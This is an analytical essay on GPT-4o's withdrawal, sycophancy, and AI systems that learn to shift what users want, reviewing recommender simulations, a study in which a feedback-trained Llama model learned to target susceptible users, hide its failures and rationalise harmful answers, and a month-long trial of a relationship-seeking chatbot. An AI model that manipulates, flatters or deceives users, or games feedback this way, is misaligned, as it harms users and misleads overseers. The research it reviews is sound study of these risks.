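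There is a serious case that these people had lost something good. Many had tried both GPT-4o and its replacement, as Mill required of his judges, and they clearly preferred GPT-4o. Unlike Frankfurt's unwilling addict, they didn't want to lose their attachment. If the model relieved someone's loneliness, a hedonist should count that relief in full, whatever produced it. Outsiders who dismiss this case because the companion was software would need to explain why users' own judgements of their lives count for so little.

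But a model could inspire this loyalty without doing its users much good. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. Cheng's participants trusted the flattering chatbot more and didn't recognise the flattery. Regular users of GPT-4o may have had the same difficulty. If so, having tried both models doesn't make them competent judges. For example, a woman can sincerely report that the chatbot understood her quarrel with her sister when it had only agreed with her.

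Grief at losing the model doesn't settle the matter either. People wanted payment to leave Facebook, then valued it less after a month away. Some GPT-4o users have not changed their minds. 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes supporters still campaigning in October 2026, including one who had asked OpenAI to release the trained model so that people could run it themselves. But users who had stopped missing it would have little reason to post.

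Flattery probably isn't the whole explanation for the protest. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that users also mourned a much later model when OpenAI announced its retirement. People may dislike losing a tool they know, as the status quo bias in the experience machine studies suggests. In Lai's study, about half of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the others. The sample is small, but the difference fits users' complaint that OpenAI had ignored their wishes.

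The protest is good evidence that the withdrawal hurt people, but much weaker evidence that GPT-4o had been good for them. Following the same people over time, including their friendships, would be more informative, as researchers have done in a month-long trial that measured attachment. In the meantime, OpenAI had good reason to give longer notice and help people move their work and saved conversations to another model, but it didn't have to keep offering the old one forever. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) points out that attachment makes it harder to withdraw a model even when it has known safety flaws, so a company that waits until nobody minds may keep a harmful model running for years.

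OpenAI says the feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier style or more warmth. This is a sensible compromise if the friendlier settings change only the tone. OpenAI could check this by giving the model the same disputes under each setting and counting how often it sides with the user.

### Whether long-term satisfaction is a better target

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the April update, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That would catch some flattery, because a man who opens a soggy cereal café on ChatGPT's advice will be less satisfied if it closes, and praise may become tiresome after a few weeks.

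A delayed rating would miss harm that the user never discovers. Suppose a chatbot assures a man that he owes his brother no apology, and the brothers stop speaking. A year later he may still be grateful for the support. He doesn't know that an apology would have ended the quarrel, so waiting longer to ask for his rating wouldn't make it more accurate.

Long-term satisfaction is also hard to train on. A rating after three months reflects hundreds of conversations and doesn't show which answers were responsible for it. Because the rating takes months to collect, OpenAI would be tempted to use a quicker measure that predicts it. Daily return is an obvious candidate, but that measure had favoured HH. People who had given up on ChatGPT would also be less likely to answer a survey, while GPT-4o's most devoted users would probably give it excellent ratings even after a year. If OpenAI had relied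 on long-term ratings, it might well have kept the model it retired.

Flattery could raise long-term satisfaction by making the alternatives less attractive. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. In one of them, participants talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks, while a control group used none. The researchers found that sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding over time. Someone affected this way might rate her chatbot more highly each month because her friends had come to seem like hard work. Training on long-term ratings can therefore reward a system for changing its users.

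OpenAI's other promises seem more useful. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. A tester can describe a quarrel between two brothers from each one's point of view and see whether the model tells both that they are right. The result doesn't depend on whether either brother likes the answer, though someone still has to decide how much agreement is too much.

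Such tests only help if the company acts on the results when they conflict with its usage figures. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating. In October, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A version like HH, which brought people back more often, would have helped to meet that goal.

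## Systems that learn to change what users want

A chatbot that makes other people's company seem like hard work can raise its ratings without giving better answers. This is a preference shift, in which a system changes what its user wants. Teachers, friends and films also change what people want, and people are often glad of it. But an AI system trained to raise a score may come to favour whichever shifts raise it, whether or not they are good for the user.

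### Why changing a user can pay

For example, a service might offer a user item A or item B in each round and earn points when she enjoys it. She already likes A, which earns 1 point a round. B earns nothing for the first ten rounds, but by then she has come to like it, and it earns 2 points a round after that. Offering A every round earns more over 15 rounds, by 15 points to 10, but offering B every round earns more over 30, by 40 points to 30. The two tie at 20 rounds.

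Nobody at the company has to intend this. A system that tries many sequences and keeps the one with the highest total over 30 rounds will settle on B. B could be chamber music or a gambling game, and nobody could tell which from the totals.

Looking further ahead is the usual remedy for shallow targets, and OpenAI promised to do so after the GPT-4o update. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that it can help or harm. Clickbait gets clicks today but loses the user's trust later, so a system that considers only the next click will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not. They report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon also lets a system use plans with many steps to change what users want, and gives those plans more time to work.

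They prove a general result for a user who has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after switching to the second. If the system can earn a higher average score after the switch than before it, then over a long enough period the highest-scoring strategy always involves switching her, however slow the switch is. If B earned nothing for 1,000 rounds instead of ten, it would still have the higher total score over any period longer than 2,000 rounds.

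Engineers often make later points count for less, which weakens the incentive. If the service runs indefinitely, A scores higher when each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, and B scores higher at 95%. The crossover is at about 93%. But discounting the future heavily enough to avoid B also makes clickbait attractive again. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users.

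### Simulated feeds that moved their users

To test whether a learning system would discover such strategies, researchers have mostly used simulated users, whose preferences they can read directly. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) represented tastes and items as directions, like points on a compass, and an item scored higher the closer it was to the user's taste. Users usually picked items they liked, and their tastes drifted towards ones they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a feed could score higher by moving users towards those tastes.

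The researchers trained one system to maximise the score of the next choice and another to maximise the total over many choices. They then scored the same recommendations in three ways: by users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. They used random recommendations as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

| System | By tastes at the time | By starting tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
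|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term total | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next choice only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term total, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system had the most engaged users, but it had shifted their tastes into one narrow region. Its recommendations had almost no value when judged by the users' original tastes. The short-sighted system caused a similar but milder shift, although it could not plan one.

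The last two rows show systems that the researchers trained on the sum of all three scores, so that moving users far from their starting or "natural" tastes lowered the total. This worked, but the long-term system's engagement fell by about 30%. The researchers call its engagement slightly lower, though a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree. The penalised system also suited users' starting tastes better than their current ones, 6.21 to 5.28.

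A real company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past recommendations and choices. The model correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it underestimated the gap because it scored the unpenalised system, which manipulated users, too highly. For an unpenalised system trained on simulated data, it estimated a combined score of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised version was close, at 15.15 against a true figure of 15.52.

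*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates political news recommendation. It starts from the fact that click records can hide why people click. Two students click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The system has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics next. A system can therefore affect its future clicks by changing something about users that it never observes or represents.

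In the simulation, the system recommended 30 posts to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Whenever users saw a post from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

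Polarising her would increase the total number of clicks. If ten right-wing posts were enough to raise her chance of clicking on left-wing posts to 75%, showing her those ten and then 20 left-wing posts would produce an expected 10 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.75 = 16 clicks, compared with 30 × 0.4 = 12 for 30 left-wing posts.

The system learned to do roughly this. It spent about the first quarter of the 30 posts finding out which side a user was on, the second quarter mostly showing posts from the other side, and the rest showing posts from the user's own side. It did this to both left-wing and right-wing users but left the centrist alone, since the simulation gave it nothing to gain from changing him. It treated new users the same way, and it learned much the same strategy each time the researchers retrained it.

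A crude strategy that recommended posts at random for the first ten, then kept to whichever source had done best, earned about as many clicks as the system. Kasirzadeh and Evans infer that the system learned to polarise people even though less harmful strategies could earn similar rewards. Their inference is a little too strong, because some of the random posts came from the opposing side, so the crude strategy also benefited from polarising people. But it didn't single anyone out, and the similar number of clicks shows that a company may gain very little from a system that does.

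El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a failure that involves no planning. An algorithm recommends items that differ along one scale, such as how intense a video is, and after each one asks the user whether she would like more or less. Her own preference is 0.2, but what she has already watched biases her answers. After t items, her stated preference is

(α × 0.2 + the sum of the items so far) / (α + t),

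where α measures how firmly she holds to her own preference. If she watches ten items with an intensity of 1 and α is 50, her stated preference rises to 0.33. If α is 5, it rises to 0.73.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang imagined a developer who tests algorithms assuming that α is 50 when it is really 5. They drew 100,000 versions of the algorithm, which differed in how far they moved after each answer. The developer's test scores correlated at 0.8 with the true scores, but the version with the best test score had a true score of 986, while the best available true score was 56,539.

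The size of this collapse is due in large part to their formula for satisfaction, which gives 100,000 points for a perfect match and only about 9,000 for a miss of 0.01. The formula also measures satisfaction against the user's shifted preference, even for the true score. So the example shows that a developer who underestimates how quickly people change can choose badly, but it doesn't show whether the change is good for them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that it isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

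### Chatbots that single out susceptible users

A chatbot can fit its words to the person it is talking to, whereas a feed can only choose among existing items. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and rated conversations about personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

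The model had already gone through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Within a few rounds of training on the ratings, it learned harmful ways to win approval. It endorsed self-destructive wishes, concealed its own failures, played down risks and agreed with extreme opinions. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic. So for the conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users susceptible and had the other 98% reward good advice. The model learned to use background details about each user to tell the two groups apart. It gave the 98% appropriate advice and behaved harmfully towards the 2%, even when the background details didn't explicitly describe the susceptible users as gullible.

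A company might easily miss this in its averages. Suppose 98% of users give a thumbs-up to 80% of answers throughout, while the susceptible 2% go from approving 20% of answers to approving 90% once the model starts telling them what they want to hear. The overall approval rate rises from 78.8% to 80.2%, which looks like a small improvement. If GPT-4o had flattered only one user in fifty, most people who tried it would have found nothing wrong.

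Standard safety tests didn't reliably reveal the problem either. Models trained on the ratings often did no worse than before on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores didn't change. Williams and colleagues then mixed in ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data. This improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, so the model looked safer than it was.

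They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but when the filtering stopped the booking assistant from falsely claiming success, the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead. Reading the trained model's reasoning wouldn't have been a reliable check, because when the researchers let it write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful answers as good for the user.

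Paid annotators are somewhat harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about them, whereas a chatbot that remembers its users has a lot of information about the people who rate it. That information also lets it help users, for example by recommending a silly comedy to someone who is grieving, so a company that removed personalisation to avoid the danger would give up much of what makes the hopeful claim attractive.

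This experiment is better evidence about targeting than about preference shifts. Most of the simulated users already wanted what the model encouraged, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. In the conversations about risky decisions, users started out unsure and the model influenced what they chose, but the researchers admit that the way those users gave ratings was unrealistic. They also trained on conversations of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harm. They attribute this to unstable training and expect the harm to grow as training methods improve.

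### Whose preferences should count

If a system has changed what someone wants, her satisfaction depends on which of her preferences we use to measure it. Carroll and colleagues (2024) formalise this problem by extending ordinary reinforcement learning, which has one reward function that scores each action in each situation. In their framework, the person has a state of mind, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and moods, and each θ has its own reward function. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. If no single strategy is best under every θ she might come to have, they call the situation normatively ambiguous, and someone has to choose which θ to use when comparing strategies.

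They compare eight answers, which we can apply to items A and B if we add three assumptions. The first is that A is still worth 1 a round to the user after she has come to like B. The other two are that without the service her tastes would stay as they are, and that she would get 0.5 a round, whether judged by her original tastes or her changed ones.

| What the system maximises | Choice over 30 rounds | Main cost |
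|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction by her preferences at each moment | B, 40 to 30 | Rewards giving her tastes that are easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction by her preferences at the end | B, 60 to 30 | Approves of nearly any change that lasts |
| Satisfaction by her preferences at the start | A, 30 to 0 | Can hold her to tastes she would have outgrown |
| Satisfaction by the preferences she would have had without the system | A, 30 to 0 | Can't help her to develop better ones |
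| Satisfaction at each moment, without altering how her preferences develop | A | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| Her immediate reaction only | A | Allows clickbait and rules out planning |
| Satisfaction by one set of preferences judged correct | Whichever that set favours | Someone has to choose the set |
| An efficient result that is no worse than having no system, by either set | At most 15 rounds of B, and A for the rest | Often permits only doing nothing |

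Existing systems use some of these rules, although their designers may not have thought of it as a choice. A feed that learns to maximise total clicks relies on the user's preferences at each moment. Standard chatbot training is closer to the rule that uses the user's preferences at the end, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. That rule favours B even more than total clicks do. Once the user has come to prefer B, she also approves of the ten rounds that changed her preferences, so B comes out ahead after 11 rounds instead of 21.

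Relying on what a user wanted at the start also has problems. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he became a believer. A system that followed his starting preferences wouldn't show him any. But if he was already a believer when the company recorded his preferences, the same system would reinforce his beliefs and pull him back if he began to doubt them. Asking him again every year wouldn't necessarily help, because the system might have influenced his answers.

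Serving a user's starting preferences can even require the system to change the user. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep pushing after he had become a poet and hated it. Most people would think the later Derek should have some say.

Choosing among these rules by asking which preferences are correct, for instance those of Railton's fully informed adviser, raises two problems. The company would have to work out what those preferences are, and Carroll and colleagues show that maximising even the correct preferences can lead a system to change the person so that she no longer holds them.

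The last rule in the table is their own proposal. Its appeal is that it allows some influence without deciding which self is right. With 15 rounds of each item, the user gets 15 judged by her old tastes, which is no worse than having no service, and 45 judged by her new ones. Ten rounds of B are enough to change her tastes, so the service could introduce her to something new as long as it gave her plenty of what she already liked. But the rule fails when the two selves disagree more sharply, as in Bob's case, where it only allows leaving him alone.

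### Education and acquired taste

Someone who took up the piano might produce the same figures as item B, with no pleasure for the first ten weeks and twice the pleasure of television after that, and we would call that learning. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob, whose numbers also fit other stories where the influence seems desirable. So even a company that records the scores accurately can't tell from them alone whether a shift was manipulation.

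Fulfilment probably requires some changes in what people want. People come to want many of the things they value most, such as novels, a craft or a particular friendship, only after some experience of them. A six-year-old who finds reading tedious is right about how it feels, but would lose a great deal if her teachers deferred to her. Mill held that competent judges of two pleasures must have experienced both, so a system that served only existing tastes would keep its users from becoming competent judges. People also seek out changes in their preferences, as when someone goes to therapy for a fear of crowds hoping to lose the desire to stay at home.

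Systems can't avoid influencing users altogether, either. In the 2022 simulation, users' tastes drifted even under random recommendations, though in the opposite direction from where the trained systems pushed them. A company's product will therefore change people even if the company refuses to consider how.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering identifies influence well, but it doesn't separate good influence from bad. It applies to any system that makes a recommendation it wouldn't have learned to make in a world where recommendations didn't affect people's preferences. A piano teacher would also meet the definition, because she probably wouldn't assign scales to a pupil whose tastes and abilities could never change.

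Other facts also help to distinguish education from manipulation. One is whether the person asked for the change, or would accept it if she knew how it was happening. A pupil can know why her teacher sets scales and still benefit from them. The left-wing user in the simulation would probably object if she learned that the feed was showing her opponents' posts to get her to click on more posts from her own side. Another is why the change was chosen. The teacher hopes her pupil will come to love music, whereas the feed would have pushed the user towards anything that brought in more clicks.

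When a system changes what a user wants, her later approval is weaker evidence in favour of the change than it seems, because successful manipulation also produces approval. Her approval counts for more if it lasts after she has spent time away from the system, heard from people who chose differently and learned what the system did. Even then, someone convinced of a conspiracy theory might still approve, so the user's earlier wishes and whether her new beliefs are true also matter.

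Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that an AI system can become very good at "satisfying wants it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow". If so, economists can't treat people's choices as independent evidence of how well off they are. Ruan proposes to judge a system instead by how much it adds to people's lasting capabilities to live well. This gives sensible answers in many cases, such as ranking learning to read, which opens up thousands of other activities, above a taste for one gambling game, which tends to crowd them out. The proposal is purely conceptual, though, and a company that adopted it would have to decide which capabilities count, a familiar problem for objective-list theories of wellbeing.

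Carroll and colleagues' framework scores actions by what a person wants at one time or another, but it doesn't let her directly state a preference about the change itself, such as "I'd like to come to enjoy poetry, but not by being nagged." They acknowledge this and suggest adding such preferences. An AI that people talk to could ask users which tastes they hope to acquire, which ones they want to keep and what methods they would resent. Their answers would record what they wanted on reflection before the shift, when the system had had less chance to influence them.

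This wouldn't cover everything, because people enjoy being surprised and can't ask in advance for a kind of music they have never heard of. Someone who drags a friend to her first opera doesn't ask permission to change her tastes, and nobody minds. But that person gains little if the friend comes to like opera, the evening lasts three hours, and the friend can say no next time. An AI could offer unfamiliar things on similar terms, as occasional suggestions that it drops when the user isn't interested. Item B requires ten rounds of something the user doesn't enjoy, and an AI should get her agreement before doing that.

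### From simulated users to real ones

In all of these simulations, the researchers decided how users would change or what they would reward. Carroll and colleagues say they set up theirs so that a long-term system would act on its incentive to manipulate. Kasirzadeh and Evans built in the rule that opposing posts polarise people, and they call their model of polarisation greatly simplified. The 75% cap was an arbitrary limit they added to keep the simulation plausible. The results therefore show that ordinary learning methods can find and exploit a weakness in users, if there is one, without being told to. They can't show how common such weaknesses are in real people or how large the effects would be.

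Williams and colleagues have a partial answer to this objection. Their result doesn't depend on typical users resembling the simulated ones, because harmful targeting appeared even when only one user in fifty did. It seems very likely that at least that share of real users would reward a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing human evaluators that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right. That experiment involved real people, but it tested their beliefs about particular questions, not lasting changes in what they wanted.

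To show that a deployed system has learned to change what users want, researchers would need evidence that users' wants change, that the system causes the change, and that it learned to do so because the change raises its score. There is some field evidence for the first two. Paying people to cut their phone use had a lasting effect, which suggests that using the apps had helped sustain demand for them. A month-long trial also found that demand for AI companionship rose after exposure. Neither finding shows that a system learned to cause the change, because an app can be habit-forming without having learned to be.

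Guess and colleagues' experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect on political hostility, which is some evidence that feeds don't polarise people as easily as the one Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated. However, the experiment didn't compare a system that plans ahead with one that doesn't, a strong effect on a small group may not show up in an average, and political loyalties are probably harder to change than tastes in video.

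A platform could test for the remaining step directly by randomly assigning some users to a system that maximises use over the next session and others to one that maximises use over three months. It would first ask everyone what they enjoy and what they would like to come to enjoy. After three months, it would give both groups the same plain selection for a few weeks, so that any lasting difference in their choices would reflect their tastes and not the ranking. It would also need to look separately at the people who seem most susceptible, since they might be too few to affect the average.

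If the three-month system had moved people towards whatever kept them on the platform longest, and away from what they had said they hoped to enjoy, that would be good evidence of manipulation. The same trial could also support the hopeful claim. Over three months, a system might help someone who asked to like poetry come to read it for pleasure. A system optimised only for the next click would have no incentive to do this.

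## A month of conversation with a relationship-seeking AI

Testing whether a feed has learned to change its users would need the platform's cooperation. Chatbots are easier to study, because researchers can run an open model themselves and decide how it behaves. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a trial of this kind with several thousand British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The trial can show whether a month of friendly conversation changes what people like and want. It can't show whether a system would discover how to change people, because the AI didn't learn from its users.

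Enock and Margetts report in *Large Language Models in the UK* that British users increasingly turn to AI for personal support and companionship. A third of the people in the month-long trial had used AI this way in the previous year, and 8% did so every week, mostly with general assistants such as ChatGPT.

### A dial for friendliness

Kirk and colleagues call an AI "relationship-seeking" if it jokes, expresses simulated emotions, claims to have lived through things, reveals more about itself over time and shows interest in the user as a friend might. They wanted to vary this behaviour in small steps without changing much else.

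They used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. The researchers collected pairs of answers to the same message, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They then searched for a single list of numbers, v, that made the first kind of answer more likely when they added it to the activations at one layer, and the second kind more likely when they subtracted it. In the trial, the model's activations A became

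A + λv,

where λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model behaved as usual, and at 1 it was at its warmest. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the model came across as more relationship-seeking in step with λ.

Telling a chatbot to be friendly would have been simpler than steering it, but users can undo such instructions. When simulated users asked for a less friendly style, models that had only been told to be friendly largely complied, while the steered model hardly changed.

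Turning up the dial also raised the model's score on tests of sycophancy, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, but its friendlier versions were probably more flattering too. Cheng and colleagues found that an AI can be warm without taking the user's side, so some of the results below may be due to flattery rather than warmth.

In the main trial, 2,026 adults, chosen to match the British census, talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a setting of the dial, a type of topic (personal and emotional, or British political debates) and an AI that either could or couldn't see their earlier conversations. About 89% finished. In a separate study, 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

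The researchers measured liking by asking people after every conversation how engaging and likeable the AI was, from 0 to 100. They measured wanting by asking once a week how sad people felt when the conversations ended, which they call separation distress. They also asked before and after the month how likely people were to seek companionship or emotional support from AI in future.

### What a month of use did

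After the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points.

| Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding AI | Average difference | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +5.4 points | Gap shrank |
| Likeable | +7.4 points | Gap shrank |
| Helpful | +0.2 points, not significant | Stable |
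| Mood straight after talking | +2.9 points | Benefit of the friendly versions faded |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points | Gap grew |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 points | Gap shrank |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 points | Measured only before and after |
| Emotional health | −0.02 standard deviations, not significant | Measured only before and after |
| Social health | +0.05 standard deviations, not significant | Measured only before and after |

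The relationship-seeking AI's engagingness fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month, but people didn't come to dislike it. The relationship-avoiding AI's engagingness rose by 0.19 points a session, which accounts for more than half of the narrowing of the gap between them. If both trends had continued, the gap would have closed after about 12 more conversations, though such trends often level off.

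A company that chose between these models using ratings of first conversations would overestimate how much more people would enjoy the friendly one, but it would still pick the model that people rated higher on day 20. The trial therefore only partly supports the complaint about short-term ratings.

Liking, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at around λ = 0.5 and were lower for the most effusive version. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were steadily more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model was equivalent to λ = 0.27, not far below the setting people found most appealing.

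Giving the AI access to a person's earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it, although 84% of the people who used this version noticed that it was personalised. This is disappointing for the hopeful claim about personal AI, because it shows that remembering a user is clearly not enough to make an AI more useful to them. But it is weak evidence against personalisation in general, since the model was fairly old and could draw only on a few weeks of short chats. An AI that chose films using years of someone's reactions might do much better.

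### Sadness at parting

Kirk and colleagues conclude that liking and wanting diverged. This conclusion depends on treating sadness at the end of a conversation as wanting, which is questionable. A student may be sad when a good course ends but have no urge to take it again. Berridge and Robinson's rats showed wanting by working for something, which is different from being sad to lose it.

Much of the rise in sadness may have been a reaction to the study ending. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the AI. Sadness also rose at every setting of the dial, so people may have reacted this way even to losing an AI designed to keep its distance. The published estimates imply that sadness rose by roughly 2.4 points a week with the relationship-seeking versions and 1.5 with the relationship-avoiding ones.

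The measure of liking isn't ideal either. People can find an argument engaging without enjoying it, and "likeable" describes the AI's character more than the pleasure of talking to it. Mood straight after a conversation is closer to what Berridge and Robinson mean by liking. The friendly versions' advantage in mood also faded, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that the pleasure of talking to them wore off.

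Kirk and colleagues accept that fading excitement and growing attachment can be healthy, as in a long marriage. They are concerned because people also felt less understood and less connected as the weeks passed, and these feelings declined faster with the friendly AI. That decline is a good reason to doubt that a deepening friendship explains the results. But on average, people still felt considerably better understood by the friendly versions, and some of the decline may have come from people forming a more accurate view of a chatbot.

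People's plans provide the stronger evidence on wanting. After a month with a relationship-seeking AI, people were 5.8 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). In the other study, one conversation with a friendly AI had no significant effect a month later. Researchers in both studies randomly assigned how friendly the AI was, so we can be fairly confident that repeated conversation with a friendly AI changed what people intended to do.

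It is less clear that this was a bad change. Someone who had never thought of telling a chatbot about a miserable day might try it, find that it helps a little and sensibly plan to do it again. They would have learned about an option, much as people learn that they like swimming. In incentive sensitisation, by contrast, the urge grows without any such discovery, but people could state the same intention in either case.

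The study included one test of behaviour. On the last day, the researchers told people that the AI's servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye or finish immediately. Participants received a fixed payment, so they weren't paid for the extra time it took to say goodbye. About 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% of those who had talked to the AI only once. But people were not significantly more likely overall to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions than to the relationship-avoiding ones. Many people said goodbye to the coldest version, perhaps out of curiosity, and 16% of them felt more negative towards it afterwards.

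The trial paid people to turn up every weekday, so it couldn't show whether they would return by choice. It could have measured wanting more directly by leaving the AI available for another month, without paying participants, and counting visits at each setting of the dial.

People with a relationship-seeking AI also placed it 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. They were 11 points more inclined to say AI seems conscious, and 5 points more inclined to believe it is. Nozick would see a problem even if people enjoyed every conversation. If someone is attached to a chatbot because she thinks it has feelings, and it has none, part of what she values isn't real. Most participants remained sceptical, though, and nobody has settled whether an AI could be conscious.

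### Four profiles from two slopes

Averages can hide people whose wanting and liking diverge sharply. To look for them, the researchers fitted one trend line to each participant's liking and another to their sadness at parting, then grouped participants by whether each line went up or down. The last column shows how many people we would expect in each group if the two trends were unrelated.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants | Expected if unrelated |
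|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | 44.8% | 39% |
| Rising | Falling | 12.7% | 18% |
| Falling | Rising | 23.4% | 29% |
| Falling | Falling | 19.1% | 14% |

Kirk and colleagues call the third group, nearly a quarter of people, "decoupled dependency", but the table doesn't support the conclusion that they were becoming dependent on a chatbot. Wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 42.5%, so if the two changes were unrelated, 29% would have shown both. The actual share was smaller because liking and wanting tended to move together, as they usually do.

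The sorting also ignores how steep each line was, so a person whose liking fell by one point over the month counts the same as one whose liking fell sharply. With trends this small, ordinary variation in people's answers can easily put them in the wrong group. Suppose someone's weekly sadness ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points. A trend fitted to four of these ratings has a standard error of 10/√5, or about 4.5 points a week, while the average rise was 1.9. A person whose sadness was really rising at the average rate would appear to be getting less sad about a third of the time.

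Liking was rated daily, which gives 20 ratings to fit a trend to, but the trend is also smaller. With the same random variation, someone whose liking was really falling by 0.17 points a session would also appear in the wrong half about a third of the time. The researchers' statistical model reduces these errors by pulling uncertain trends towards the average, but it can't eliminate them. We therefore can't tell from the published shares how many of the 23% really wanted the AI more while liking it less.

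Random assignment makes the comparison between settings more reliable, because noise should affect them all alike. The researchers report that for every 20 people who used a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person fell into the third group. Their figures imply shares of roughly 26% and 21%, respectively. For every 12 people who had emotional conversations with a friendly AI instead of political ones with a cold AI, one more person fell into that group.

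Epidemiologists call this figure the "number needed to harm", but here the extra person counted as harmed is only someone whose trend crossed zero. The trial had already found that the friendly AI slightly lowered the average trend in liking and slightly raised the trend in sadness. Small shifts like these will always push some people across zero, even if everyone changes by the same amount. The figure therefore mostly restates the average result and doesn't identify a vulnerable minority. A further analysis avoided the arbitrary cut-off by using the size of the trends. It also found a wider gap between wanting and liking in the companionship conditions, which supports the average result.

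The researchers looked for people whom friendly AI affects more than others. Heavy users of AI and people who started out enthusiastic about friendly AI became more attached in general. But the researchers also ran 104 tests of whether some kinds of people reacted more strongly specifically to emotional conversation with a friendly AI, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

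### No discernible gain in health

Before and after the month, people answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The relationship-seeking AI had no clear effect on either score. The 95% intervals for the effect ran from −0.10 to 0.06 standard deviations for emotional health and from −0.04 to 0.13 for social health.

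These intervals rule out large effects in either direction, but not benefits or harms as big as the 0.06 that people gained by leaving Facebook. Participants also spent only about two to three and a half hours in total talking to the AI, so a large change would have been surprising.

A hedonist would add that the main benefit of the conversations was a slightly better mood straight afterwards, which the questionnaires miss. If the 2.9-point lift lasted half an hour after each of 21 conversations, it would average less than 0.1 points on a 100-point scale over a month's waking hours. No monthly questionnaire could detect that. It would still be a small good, though too small to justify giving up much else.

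The topic of conversation mattered slightly more than the AI's manner. People who talked about their feelings for a month ended with emotional health 0.09 standard deviations lower than people who talked about politics. They also rated the AI 4 points less helpful. Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had talked to the AI only once, to find out whether emotional conversations did harm or political ones did good. The politics group's emotional health was 0.16 higher than that of the single-conversation group (interval 0.08 to 0.25), while the feelings group's was about the same (−0.01, with a printed interval of −0.07 to 0.10). Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations with AI take the place of something better.

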